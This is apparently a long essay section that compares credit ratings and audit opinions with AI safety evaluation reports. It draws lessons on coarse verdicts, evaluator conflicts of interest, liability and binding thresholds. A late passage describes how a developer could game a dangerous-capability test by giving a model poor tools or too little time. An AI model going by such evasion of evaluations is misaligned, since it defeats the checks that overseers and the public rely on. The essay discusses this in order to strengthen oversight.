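Regulators have attached consequences to the grades since the 1930s. In 1931, American officials let national banks carry bonds graded Baa or higher at cost, but made them write off part of the value of lower-graded bonds. A borrower just below such a cutoff therefore has a strong reason to want a slightly better grade.

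### The finer grades of 1982

*The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999) reports that Moody's refined its rating scale on 26 April 1982, for the first time in 73 years. Moody's added the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to its letters, so a bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3. The number 1 marks the higher end of a letter grade, 2 the middle and 3 the lower end (Moody's, 2019).

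This gave researchers a rare chance to measure the information that the broad letter grades had left out. Grades normally change because something has happened to the borrower, so it is hard to tell whether investors are reacting to the grade or to the event. Kliger and Sarig (2000) point out in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* that in 1982 the borrowers' risks had not changed, Moody's gave no warning, and it refined all its grades at once. Splitting a letter grade also moved no bond across the investment-grade line, so rules tied to that line applied as before. If prices moved, the most likely cause was the added detail.

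When a company's new grade was better than investors had expected, its debt rose in value and its shares fell. The opposite happened when the grade was worse than expected. The value of the whole company stayed the same.

Shares fell on good news about credit because lenders get at most what the company owes them, while shareholders keep whatever is left. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes $80 million. If its business is steady, it is equally likely to end up worth $80 million or $120 million. Lenders get their $80 million either way, and shareholders get $20 million on average. If its business is volatile, it is equally likely to end up worth $50 million or $150 million. Lenders get $65 million on average, and shareholders get $35 million.

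Investors who can't tell which kind of company it is will value the debt at $72.5 million and the shares at $27.5 million. If a finer grade shows that the company is steady, the debt rises to $80 million and the shares fall to $20 million, leaving the total at $100 million. Kliger and Sarig found the same pattern in the prices of options, which are worth more when investors expect a share price to swing widely. After better-than-expected grades, option prices implied smaller swings.

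Professional investors had a strong incentive to work out the missing detail themselves, and had partly succeeded. Tang (2009), in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, found that the interest rates on companies' debt before the change partly predicted which way the new grades would go. But borrowing costs still fell further for companies that came out better under the new grades than for those that came out worse. The companies that came out better also issued more debt and invested more afterwards.

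Like the insurer in the earlier example, lenders who see only a broad letter grade charge every borrower in that grade for its average risk. The safest companies in the grade therefore pay too much to borrow, and finer grades give them a reason to borrow more.

Moody's had nine letter grades before the change, more than the five well-placed grades that kept 92 per cent of the variance in the earlier calculation for a bell curve. Finer grades were still useful to lenders, because they set prices on very large sums and small differences in risk are worth money to them.

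This evidence is unusually clean because the change in rating procedure reflected only rating information. Mora and Aintablian (2006), in *A Fabricated Ceiling?*, knew of no other study of such a change. Less direct studies also point to useful detail beyond the letter grade. *The Information Value of Credit Rating Reports* finds that the tone of the reports S&P publishes with its grades is related to how prices move at a downgrade. Bannier (2007) found that rating announcements became more informative after Moody's introduced a "watchlist" of borrowers whose grades are under review. The watchlist works much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.

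Coarse grades can also be valuable when all the detail is public. In 1909 John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities, sorting most listed American railway bonds into letter grades. No regulation used the ratings, and public information largely explained them. Yet Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that interest rates rose on bonds that Moody graded lower than their prices implied. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed substantially for the bonds he graded, a sign that traders were less worried about dealing with someone better informed. By Blackwell's theorem, a letter grade is worthless to someone who has already absorbed the evidence behind it, so most investors in 1909 evidently hadn't absorbed that evidence.

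### Why an agency might choose broad grades

Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, explain coarse ratings with a version of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model. The rating agency cares about both borrowers, who want high grades, and investors, who want accurate ones. It would like to exaggerate a little, but would rather be accurate than exaggerate a lot. Broad grades keep the agency mostly honest, as they do the biased evaluator in the original model, because moving a borrower up a whole grade would exaggerate more than the agency wants.

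In this model, exact grades would direct investment better, but investors wouldn't believe them. Broad grades are therefore the best the agency can credibly offer. Goel and Thakor also find that competition between agencies can make grades even coarser.

The events of 1982 fit this theory only partly. Borrowers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet when Moody's roughly tripled the number of grades over much of its scale, investors believed the new ones. Investors were therefore willing to trust a finer scale than the nine letters, despite the agency's conflict of interest. This is consistent with the theory, because cheap-talk models usually have several equilibria and people can be stuck in a less informative one. But it means that the number of grades an agency uses is a poor measure of its bias.

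*Can information imprecision be valuable?* (Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, 2024) reaches a different conclusion about welfare. In the paper's model, a rating agency can commit to honest, exact grades, but society is sometimes better off if it doesn't issue them. This is because a grade affects how much a company pays to borrow, which affects how hard its owners work.

Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 130 if it succeeds. Good companies always succeed. Middling companies succeed 90 per cent of the time if their owners make an effort that costs them 6, and 60 per cent of the time otherwise. If an exact grade identifies a company as middling, lenders must ask for a repayment of at least 111 to break even. The owners would then gain only 0.3 × (130 − 111), or 5.7, from making the effort, so they wouldn't. Lenders foresee this and refuse the loan.

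Now suppose one grade covers equal numbers of good and middling companies. Lenders ask for a repayment of about 105. Effort is then worth about 7.4 to the owners of a middling company, so they make the effort. A project with a net value of 11 goes ahead, which would not have happened under exact grades. The good companies bear the cost by repaying about 5 more than their own risk warrants.

A broad AI safety grade would have this benefit only if it led the developer of a middling model to spend more on safety. It could easily do the opposite, because a developer that shares a grade with safer rivals gains less by improving.

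Kovbasyuk shows that secrecy about fees can also force an agency to use broad grades. If buyers trusted exact ratings but couldn't see the fees, a seller could secretly offer the agency more for the top rating. Buyers can anticipate this, so exact ratings lose credibility. A top grade that covers a wide range is harder to abuse. Buyers assume a product with that grade is average for the range, so the grade is worth less to the seller, who also has to pay the higher fee for every product in the range.

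If the fees are public, buyers can see the agency's incentives and exact ratings become possible. Kovbasyuk notes that American law requires underwriters, the firms that sell new securities, to disclose their commissions, but doesn't require rating agencies to disclose their fees.

### When rules depend on the grade

A high grade can be valuable to a borrower even if it gives investors no information, because regulators treat highly rated bonds more favourably. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) shows that such rules can make ratings more or less informative, but always increase the number of highly rated securities.

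A simple example shows both effects. Suppose that out of 100 bonds, 40 are good and 60 are bad. A good bond is worth 10 more to investors than it costs, and a bad one 10 less. A high grade adds a regulatory benefit, such as letting a bank hold less capital against the bond. The agency collects all the gains as fees and pays 4.5 to find out whether a bond is good. It can check every bond and give high grades only to the good ones, or skip the checks and give high grades to all of them.

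| Regulatory benefit per bond | Profit from checking | Profit from grading everything highly | What the agency does | Highly graded bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −200 | Issues no grades | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | Checks every bond | 40 |
| 4 | 110 | 200 | Grades everything highly | 100 |

A small regulatory benefit for highly rated bonds makes it profitable for a rating agency to check bonds, so investors learn which ones are good. If the benefit is large, the agency profits more by giving high grades without checking. Investors then know that the grade carries no information about the bond, and they pay for the regulatory benefit.

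The line between two grades can matter even when regulation doesn't depend on it. In 2005 the bank Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices combined the agencies' ratings, and some bonds on which the agencies disagreed moved from high-yield to investment grade. The change didn't affect how regulators treated these bonds, but Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014), in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*, found that the bonds' yields fell by an abnormal 0.21 percentage points, or $210,000 a year on $100 million of debt. They attribute the fall to investment managers' own practices.

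Regulators may still have reason to use ratings. Kurlat and Veldkamp (2011), in *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information*, warn that if ratings are not required, investors may not pay for information they can partly infer from prices, and borrowers may not pay if they expect investors to. Efing (2013) concludes from another model that welfare gains are largest when regulators both keep capital rules based on ratings and discipline the rating agencies.

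### What happened when agencies became easier to sue

American lawmakers tried to discipline rating agencies after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, in which many highly rated mortgage securities defaulted. Before then, agencies usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, an investor only had to show that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security reasonably. The Act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, to penalise agencies.

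Under these penalties, an agency risked a lawsuit if a company with a high grade defaulted, but hardly anyone would sue over a low grade for a company that survived. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested two predictions. The agencies might investigate more carefully and become more accurate, or they might protect their reputations by giving lower grades than the evidence warranted, as in Morris's model of advisers who fear seeming biased.

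They examined 26,625 rating announcements for the bonds of nonfinancial American companies from January 2006 to May 2012. They looked separately at industries in which Fitch had little business. Earlier research suggested that Moody's and S&P guard their reputations more carefully in such industries, because weaker competition gives them more profit to lose.

| After the Act | All industries | Industries with little business for Fitch |
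|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a "false warning" | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price around a downgrade | from 1.02% to 0.65% | from 1.49% to 0.40% |
| Average fall in share price around a downgrade | from 2.46% to 1.25% | smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

The results support the reputation explanation. Investors reacted less to downgrades, as they would if they thought agencies were downgrading partly to protect themselves. Their reactions to upgrades didn't change significantly. The agencies also changed grades by fewer steps at a time.

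The figures for grades and false warnings depend heavily on statistical adjustments. Without them, the average grade improved after the Act, from BB+ to BBB−, and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 per cent. The economy was recovering and companies' finances were stronger, so the result depends on a model of what grades companies deserved. Dimitrov and colleagues checked this by adding measures of the business cycle and looking at the 2001 recession. They found that grades became stricter after that recession too, though apparently not because of reputation, and that investors' reactions to downgrades didn't change.

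The term "false warning" is also misleading, because it covers every speculative grade for a bond that didn't default within a year. If a bond has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, an accurate speculative grade will count as a false warning 98 per cent of the time. So the measure again mostly counts low grades. Extending the period to two years, or counting only lower grades, gave similar results but didn't remove the problem. The price reactions are better evidence, although the overall result for shares is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

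Downgrades may also have become less informative because the agencies knew less. Under the Act, the SEC removed an exemption that had let companies share non-public information selectively with the agencies. It did so in October 2010, less than three months after the new liability rules took effect. *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes research which found that companies then passed on less bad news and that downgrades came later. A late downgrade moves prices less because investors have already heard the news. The loss of information doesn't readily explain why the effect was so much stronger where Fitch had little business, so both explanations may be partly right.

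Later studies disagree about how widely the result applies. *The impact of the Dodd Frank act on the informational content* supports it, finding that Fitch's ratings had less effect on borrowing costs after the Act and that fewer companies asked for them. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, found that the effect depended on how complex the rated asset was, and that in some cases ratings became more informative. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the Act compared with similar unrated companies.

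Another part of the Act made the agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new securities. In their most direct response to liability, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, as Dimitrov and colleagues recount. The market for asset-backed securities, which bundle many loans together, froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for complex products of this kind.

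### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI evaluation has far less data. Only a dozen or so developers have frontier safety policies, no market prices a model's risk, and nobody has observed the catastrophes the policies are meant to prevent. Even the rating data contain few of the worst errors. Dimitrov and colleagues couldn't test whether the Act had made dangerous mistakes less common, because no investment-grade bond in their sample defaulted within a year of its rating. An AI regulator would face the same problem with far fewer cases.

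The evidence from 1982 applies best to readers who set prices, as bond investors do. For insurers, the comparison probably understates how much information is lost, because Moody's nine letter grades left out enough to move prices and OpenAI has only two named levels. Test results published alongside the verdict make up for some of this loss, as rating reports do for bonds.

An AI evaluator could copy the 1982 refinement by grading every model within an existing category as high, middle or low, all on the same day and without new tests. If insurers then changed their premiums or large customers changed their precautions, the old category had left out information they needed.

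Both credit rating and AI evaluation have examiners paid by the party they examine. The conflict of interest is sharper in AI, where a company's own staff usually issue the main verdict. Accenture, which Anthropic pays as an outside contractor, is in a position closer to that of the rating agencies. Kovbasyuk's argument implies that the public should know the terms of such contracts. The announced budget doesn't show whether Accenture would lose later work if it reported an unwelcome finding.

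Credit ratings and AI safety verdicts also both have consequences that depend on which side of a threshold a result falls. A verdict below a capability threshold, for example, can spare a company expensive safeguards. But the agency in Opp, Opp and Harris's model makes money by selling high grades to many borrowers, and a company judging its own few AI models doesn't. Their warning would apply more directly if governments required an outside certificate before release and let developers choose who issued it.

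The liability evidence suggests that an outside evaluator who could be sued only for missing a danger would issue harsher verdicts, and that readers would learn less from each one. A company judging its own model would have less reason to be harsh, because a harsh verdict would also reduce its sales. Punishing careless investigation instead of wrong conclusions may not solve the problem. Dodd-Frank's standard for private lawsuits already targeted careless investigation, and if Dimitrov and colleagues are right, the rating agencies lowered their grades anyway.

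## What audit opinions show about pass-fail reports

Company auditors report on an even coarser scale than credit raters. They spend months testing transactions, inspecting internal controls and questioning managers' estimates to check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. They then publish an opinion in largely standard wording. An "unqualified", or clean, opinion means they consider the accounts fair in all important respects. Auditors can also accept the accounts except for a stated problem, reject them, or decline to give an opinion. But most companies on large stock markets get the standard clean opinion, according to Minutti-Meza's (2021) research review, *The art of conversation*. He compares this opinion to an emissions test, from which a car's owner learns that the car passed but not how it compares with other cars.

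A clean opinion can cover very different accounts, because many of the figures in them are estimates. Suppose a company sets money aside for legal claims, and its auditor would accept any figure from £80 million to £120 million. The company sets aside £118 million one year and lowers the figure to £82 million the next without paying any claims, which adds £36 million to its profit. The auditor issues a clean opinion both times, although the estimate has moved from near the top of the acceptable range to near the bottom.

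Auditors in the United States must also add a "going-concern" warning if they have substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, usually for another year. The warning can accompany a clean opinion, because it doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. It doesn't include a probability, so readers can't tell whether the company has a 15 per cent or an 80 per cent chance of failing.

### How often the warnings are wrong

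Researchers can count the outcomes of going-concern warnings, unlike those of most AI safety verdicts. Audit Analytics, a research firm, counted 1,785 such warnings in the United States for 2018. Of the companies that received them, 310 filed no audit opinion for 2019 because they had closed, gone private or stopped reporting. The rest, more than four in five, were still filing audited accounts a year later.

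Auditors also miss many failures. American studies from 1989 to 2005 repeatedly found that only about half of bankrupt companies had received a warning beforehand. In Britain, the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield examined the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022 and found that three in four had received no warning in the previous year's audit report. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, replied that the researchers had neglected the responsibility of company directors and the government's failure to reform auditing. Those objections concern who is to blame and don't affect the count. The American studies counted bankruptcies and the British one counted collapses, so the two rates don't show that British auditors are worse.

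Both kinds of error would be common even if auditors judged every risk perfectly. Suppose 9,600 companies each have a 0.5 per cent chance of going bankrupt within a year, 400 each have a 12 per cent chance, and auditors warn about exactly those 400. On average, 48 companies in each group will go bankrupt, so half of all bankruptcies will come without a warning, and 88 per cent of the companies with a warning will survive. The warning is still very informative, because a company that receives one is 24 times as likely to go bankrupt as a company that doesn't.

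The evidence on real warnings is more mixed. Minutti-Meza describes a study in which he and others improved the predictions of several statistical models of default by adding going-concern warnings. The auditors had evidently noticed something the financial data didn't capture. Share prices often fall around a warning, but Myers and colleagues found in 2018 that in the United States most of this reaction was to earnings figures that companies released at the same time.

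### Lawsuits and the decision to warn

The risk of a lawsuit also affects where auditors set the threshold between pass and fail. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) explains that the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 significantly reduced auditors' liability in lawsuits over publicly traded clients. American lawmakers later did the opposite for rating agencies, increasing their liability.

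Geiger and Raghunandan studied the last audit reports of 383 public companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. They controlled for each company's size, its financial stress, whether it had already defaulted, and how long the audit and the bankruptcy filing took. Auditors were less likely to have warned about these companies after the Act than before it. The researchers concluded in the Journal of Accountancy that auditors had become less worried about being sued. Auditors gave fewer warnings to companies that had shown little financial stress, where they had more leeway in choosing the type of opinion.

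A shift in the cut-off would produce this pattern. If auditors raised the risk of failure that triggers a warning from 10 per cent to 20 per cent, a company at 15 per cent would lose its warning even though nothing about it had changed.

A sample of bankrupt companies can show that auditors missed more failures, but not whether they also raised fewer false alarms. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, therefore looked at 1,871 companies that were in financial difficulty in 1992–93, 1996–97 or 1999–2000, whether or not they later failed. In this sample too, auditors warned less readily after the reform. Both studies compare periods before and after a law that covered all publicly traded companies at once, so another change in the late 1990s could explain part of the result.

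The evidence suggests that auditors can reach a different verdict on the same finding when their legal position changes. Fewer warnings don't necessarily mean less information, because moving the cut-off for a warning helps some readers and hurts others.

Auditors may also warn to protect themselves from lawsuits. This is hard to test, because they are more likely to warn about companies whose investors are likely to sue. Suppose a warning lowers the chance of a lawsuit from 10 to 6 per cent at high-risk companies and from 2 to 1 per cent at low-risk ones. If auditors warned only about the high-risk companies, 6 per cent of companies with warnings would be sued, compared with 2 per cent of those without.

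| Companies | With a warning | Auditor sued | Without a warning | Auditor sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 800 | 48 | 200 | 20 |
| Low-risk | 200 | 2 | 800 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that warnings attract lawsuits. Kaplan and Williams, in *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation* (2013), dealt with this by estimating together how the risk of a lawsuit affects the decision to warn and how a warning affects the chance of a lawsuit. They found that auditors warned more often when that risk was higher, and that warnings were associated with fewer lawsuits.

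In an interview with the W. P. Carey School of Business (2013), Kaplan took a favourable view of this, saying the law encourages auditors "to do the right thing" and alert investors to companies in trouble. He may be right, since an auditor who faces no penalty for silence has little reason to upset a client. But an auditor who warns mainly for self-protection will also warn about companies that don't deserve it, as reputational theory predicts when missed dangers harm a reputation much more than false alarms do. Researchers can't tell from lawsuit data which effect is larger. They would need to know how often the companies that received the extra warnings went on to fail.

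### Longer reports in Britain

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries decided that investors needed more than a pass or a fail. Auditors had long been able to add explanatory paragraphs to a clean opinion. Schmidt, Thompson and Czerney analysed more than 30,000 clean American opinions from 2000 to 2009 and found that companies whose reports contained such paragraphs were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. Investors hardly reacted to these paragraphs. UT Austin's *Investors May Be Missing Hidden Warnings in Audit Reports* (2015) suggests that investors overlooked the warnings, although some may have learned about the problems elsewhere.

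Britain was the first country to require much longer reports. Since September 2013, auditors of companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange have had to describe the risks of material misstatement (errors big enough to matter) that most affected their work. They must also explain the audit's scope and how large an error they would consider material.

Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, used difference-in-differences to test whether investors responded to the new reports. They compared the premium-listed companies with companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, which kept the old report. For two years before and two years after the change, they measured how much share prices moved and how many shares were traded in the days around the release of each annual report. An equal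 increase in both groups would probably have had another cause, but a larger increase at the premium-listed companies would have suggested that the new reports gave investors new information.

They found no significant increase. The report's length, the number of risks it covered, and whether it included risks that the company's audit committee had not mentioned also made no difference. Audit fees and the researchers' main measure of audit quality didn't change noticeably either.

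Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, tested three explanations. The first was that investors needed more time to absorb the new text, but share prices didn't react over a longer period either. The second was that the risks described in the reports were irrelevant to a company's value, but statistical tests of how investors price earnings and assets suggested that they were relevant. The third was that investors already knew about the risks. The researchers searched earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference call transcripts by hand, and found that companies had already disclosed the vast majority of the risks.

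A study that finds no effect may be too small to detect one. Lennox and colleagues calculated that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average price change of 0.187 per cent for each additional risk, or £1.87 million for a company worth £1 billion. A large average reaction is therefore unlikely, but a few reports could still have contained important news without changing the average enough to detect.

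Some studies found larger effects. Lauren Reid's *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors* found that the gap between better- and worse-informed investors narrowed after the British reform, especially at companies the public knew less about. However, audit committees had to start publishing their own account of important accounting risks at the same time, so the auditors' text may not have been the cause. Porumb and colleagues found that companies got easier loan terms after the change, and that lenders offered slightly better terms to those with fewer reported risks. Lenders negotiate with one borrower at a time and may read an audit report more closely than most shareholders do.

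### Cautious, balanced or optimistic

The British rule required auditors to describe what they had examined, but not what they had concluded about it. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, tried adding conclusions to a few reports in early 2014. Cates (2014), then KPMG's head of audit in Britain, argued in *Audit reports* that labelling each item "acceptable" would add little, because a clean opinion already implies it. KPMG instead published "graduated findings", which showed where a company's estimates fell within the range the auditor considered reasonable.

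KPMG described one set of estimates at the engine maker Rolls-Royce as leading to "mildly cautious" profits. At the mining company New World Resources, it found the estimated cost of closing and restoring sites acceptable but "mildly optimistic", which made the recorded liability somewhat lower than it might have been. In the legal claims example, both opinions were clean, but the same scale would have shown that the estimates went from cautious to optimistic.

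That September KPMG offered such findings to all its British clients. Companies had to accept or decline before the final audit began, so that they couldn't wait to see whether the findings were flattering. *Sharing audit insights* (Collins and Cates, 2014) explains that KPMG felt it couldn't require clients to accept, because an auditor's findings are confidential and can't be published without the client's permission. In a KPMG survey, 80 per cent of respondents thought that audit reports should include findings.

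Few companies accepted. By May 2020 KPMG had published graduated findings for only 14 of them, its British chairman told a parliamentary committee (Michael, 2020, in *Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee Inquiry into Delivering Audit Reform*). Academics working for the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, later read 396 reports from 2021. Nine contained graduated findings, all from one firm, according to the FRC's *Snapshot 4*. Another 47 contained what the FRC calls binary findings, which mostly stated whether an estimate was within an acceptable range and occasionally added that it was cautious or optimistic.

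A company might refuse graduated findings because it expects a bad grade, dislikes being unusual, or has a board on which nobody has raised the matter. When nearly every company refuses, investors can't treat refusal as bad news, so companies face no pressure to accept. In 2019 the parliamentary committee recommended making graduated findings compulsory, according to ICAS's *BEIS Committee publishes recommendations for the Future of Audit*, but a government-commissioned review later that year preferred to leave them to the market. In January 2026 the government abandoned the wider audit reforms it had promised since 2018, citing cost (Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026)).

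Those promises followed the collapse of Carillion, a construction and services company that KPMG had audited for 19 years. KPMG's long report on the 2016 accounts covered the right subjects, including how much revenue Carillion expected from its contracts. In it, KPMG said these estimates required a lot of judgement, rated the risk lower than the year before, and listed seven generic audit procedures. In 2017 Carillion wrote off more than £1 billion on its contracts, and in January 2018 it went into liquidation. Minutti-Meza read the long reports on 11 British companies that later had scandals, and thought none would have alerted a reader to poor accounting. He chose these cases knowing how they ended, but that should have made any warnings easier to spot.

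Too few companies accepted graduated findings for researchers to measure their effect on share prices with any confidence. But in a laboratory experiment by Elliott and colleagues, participants valued companies more highly when the auditor's comments indicated better financial reporting, which suggests that readers can use an auditor's grades.

### Critical audit matters in the United States

Auditors of the largest listed companies in America have had to report "critical audit matters" since June 2019, and auditors of other companies since December 2020. These matters concern an important part of the accounts and required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgement. The American rule produces shorter lists than the international one. For 2019, the consumer goods company Unilever had two critical audit matters in its American filing, while its annual report under the international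 rule had the same two and three more. An investor who judged the company's safety by counting the risks listed would have reached a different conclusion from each document.

*The Disclosure and Consequences of US Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) also used difference-in-differences. It found that companies significantly changed the footnotes that the critical audit matters referred to, but that investors on average didn't react to the new disclosures. But share prices fell when an auditor reported a matter that investors hadn't expected, a result that the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* highlights. This fits the British finding that most disclosures had no effect because they weren't news.

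Longer reports might even mislead readers. *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) finds that, among the first companies to report critical audit matters, those with more extensive disclosures had more volatile share prices. The paper raises the possibility that investors mistook longer disclosures for a sign of greater risk. But complicated companies probably have both longer disclosures and more volatile shares, and comparing different companies at one time can't easily separate the two explanations.

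Newer studies have looked at investors who have fewer other sources of information. *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2025) studied AIM, whose companies had to adopt the long report in 2017. Investors know less about these companies, so they should have had more to learn from the report. In an early version of the study, trading around annual reports increased only marginally, and the result disappeared under some other measures. The evidence from China is mixed. *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report* (Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2022) compared Hong Kong with mainland China, which introduced the rule a year later, and concluded that the reports gave little information that was specific to a company or relevant to its value. Goh and colleagues, however, found a stronger market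 reaction on the mainland, especially for smaller companies and those followed by fewer analysts.

### Why more text contained so little news

Boilerplate is part of the explanation. *Key Audit Matters 2022* (Li, 2022) found that in New Zealand an average of 84 per cent of the key audit matters in 2021 reports were repeated from 2020. Repetition can be reasonable, since a bank's loan losses are hard to estimate every year, but an auditor also has a legal reason to keep an old item. In experiments, mock jurors judged an auditor more negligent for missing an error if the auditor had removed the relevant matter from the report than if it was still there. Two other experiments found that disclosing a matter reduced the auditor's perceived liability, although one found the opposite. If lawyers expect disclosure to work as a disclaimer, auditors will want to mention every risk without taking a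 definite position on any of them.

The rules also discourage auditors from reporting new information. Under the international standard, auditors choose key matters from those they have already discussed with the company's board or its audit committee. They should avoid "inappropriately" being the source of original information, which the standard defines as anything about the company that it hasn't made public itself. If the company has left out something important, the auditor may encourage managers to disclose it. Under such a rule, investors will almost certainly find little in the audit report that they couldn't find elsewhere. Auditors often know more than they publish. Minutti-Meza notes that they sometimes grade each risk as high or medium in private presentations to the audit committee.

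Auditors gain little by being more open. Their fees didn't rise noticeably when the new reports were introduced, and a candid comment can start a dispute with the company's managers. Investors can't easily reward good auditors either, because a report with nothing alarming in it could come from a thorough audit of a sound company or a careless audit of a bad one.

The reports may have had more effect on the companies than on investors. A finance director who knows that the auditor will draw attention to an estimate has a reason to explain it better or choose a more defensible figure, and the changed footnotes in the American study are direct evidence of this. Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs*, found that after the British reform, companies' accounts contained fewer unusual adjustments of the kind that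 managers use to flatter profits. Meeting or just beating analysts' forecasts, which can also be a sign of manipulation, became less common too. Gutierrez and colleagues could not reproduce some of these results, and found that others depended on the years included and the method of calculation.

Prior knowledge is the best supported of these explanations, because Lennox and colleagues checked it document by document and the American exception for unexpected matters also supports it. It is partly a result of the rule against original information. Boilerplate is common but can't be the full explanation, since the British risks were related to companies' value. There is good evidence that companies changed their footnotes, but whether the quality of the accounts themselves changed is disputed.

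### What carries over to AI evaluation

Permission to say more may therefore make AI safety reports longer without making them much more informative. An AI company could describe each danger and the tests it ran, as KPMG did with Carillion's contracts, and still not reveal how close the model came to a threshold. An outside reviewer would add more by judging whether the company's conclusion was cautious, balanced or optimistic. METR came close to this when it objected to Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research by a factor of "less than two", saying that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In KPMG's terms, Anthropic's public statement was acceptable but optimistic.

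KPMG's experience also suggests that few AI companies would volunteer for such grades, even if readers wanted them. Evaluators who may publish only what the company has cleared face much the same limit as auditors who must avoid disclosing information the company has not made public.

There are two reasons to expect detail to be more useful in AI reports than in audit reports. First, large listed companies hold conference calls and have analysts who study them full time, so an auditor has little left to reveal. Outsiders have far fewer sources on an unreleased model or a company's internal monitoring, so a report on either is more likely to tell them something new. Second, the audit studies mostly measure how shareholders react, but a regulator or an insurer might use details that didn't move a share price.

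Anyone testing whether fuller AI reports work should also look at what companies do before publication. If a company fixes a weak argument because it knows a reviewer will criticise it, the final review will contain less criticism, and readers may think the reviewer contributed nothing. METR reviews both the original and the revised text of Anthropic's reports, which lets readers see that contribution.

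## When a coarse verdict is the better report, and how to keep the detail

British investors learned little from longer audit reports, so more detail doesn't always make a report better. A short verdict is also useful because a company can promise in advance to act on it, and outsiders can check whether the company kept its promise.

### A line that binds the company

When Anthropic replaced its fixed safety levels with written arguments in February 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company would now judge its own arguments, and that a company that badly wants to release a model can always find an argument that convinces itself. In his view, the old levels were meant to constrain Anthropic. Once a model reached a level, the company had to provide the agreed protection, however expensive that had become, or admit that it hadn't.

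A rule like this can lead to better decisions than judging each case, even though it ignores most of the evidence. In the earlier example, four models have a 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 8 per cent chance of an incident that does 100 units of harm, and a safeguard costs 1 unit. The company should use the safeguard whenever the risk exceeds 1 per cent. Suppose it knows the exact risk, but the pressure of an approaching release leads it to accept anything up to 3 per cent. It then uses the safeguard only for the 8 per cent model, and its average loss is (0.1 + 0.5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 0.9 units. If it had committed to a threshold of 1 per cent, its average loss would be 0.65 units. Even a badly chosen threshold of 0.3 per cent would bring the average loss to only 0.775 units.

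The rule does worse if circumstances change a lot. If the safeguard turned out to cost 6 units, a company bound to the line at 1 per cent would pay 3.15 units on average, compared with 2.65 if it never used the safeguard.

Companies therefore need a way to change their thresholds, but this also lets them move a threshold just as a model approaches it. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes that respond to a pending event. He also wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release something will find reasons why it doesn't.

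Anthropic's rewording of its novel-weapons threshold shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell a correction from an excuse. A company could reduce this doubt by applying new wording only to models it hasn't begun to test, and by publishing its verdict under both the old and the new wording for a while. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors write down their questions, measurements and criteria before they see any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study.

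A company can also get around a threshold without changing it. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's Law, people's tendency to improve a measurement instead of the thing it stands for once the measurement becomes a target. A company that wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could give the model poor tools or too little time. Outsiders can detect this only if the company publishes how it ran the test, so those details matter more when the threshold is binding.

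A company can make a binding commitment without issuing a coarse report. It can promise to act if a risk reaches 1 per cent and still publish an estimate of 0.9 per cent. The commitment conflicts with detailed reporting only if it makes staff less candid. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers it an advantage that the company's new risk reports don't automatically block a release, and Mowshowitz agrees that this makes them more likely to be honest and complete. A company could keep both the commitment and the candour by having one group apply the binding threshold and another write the full assessment.

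### Compliance, plain language and secrecy

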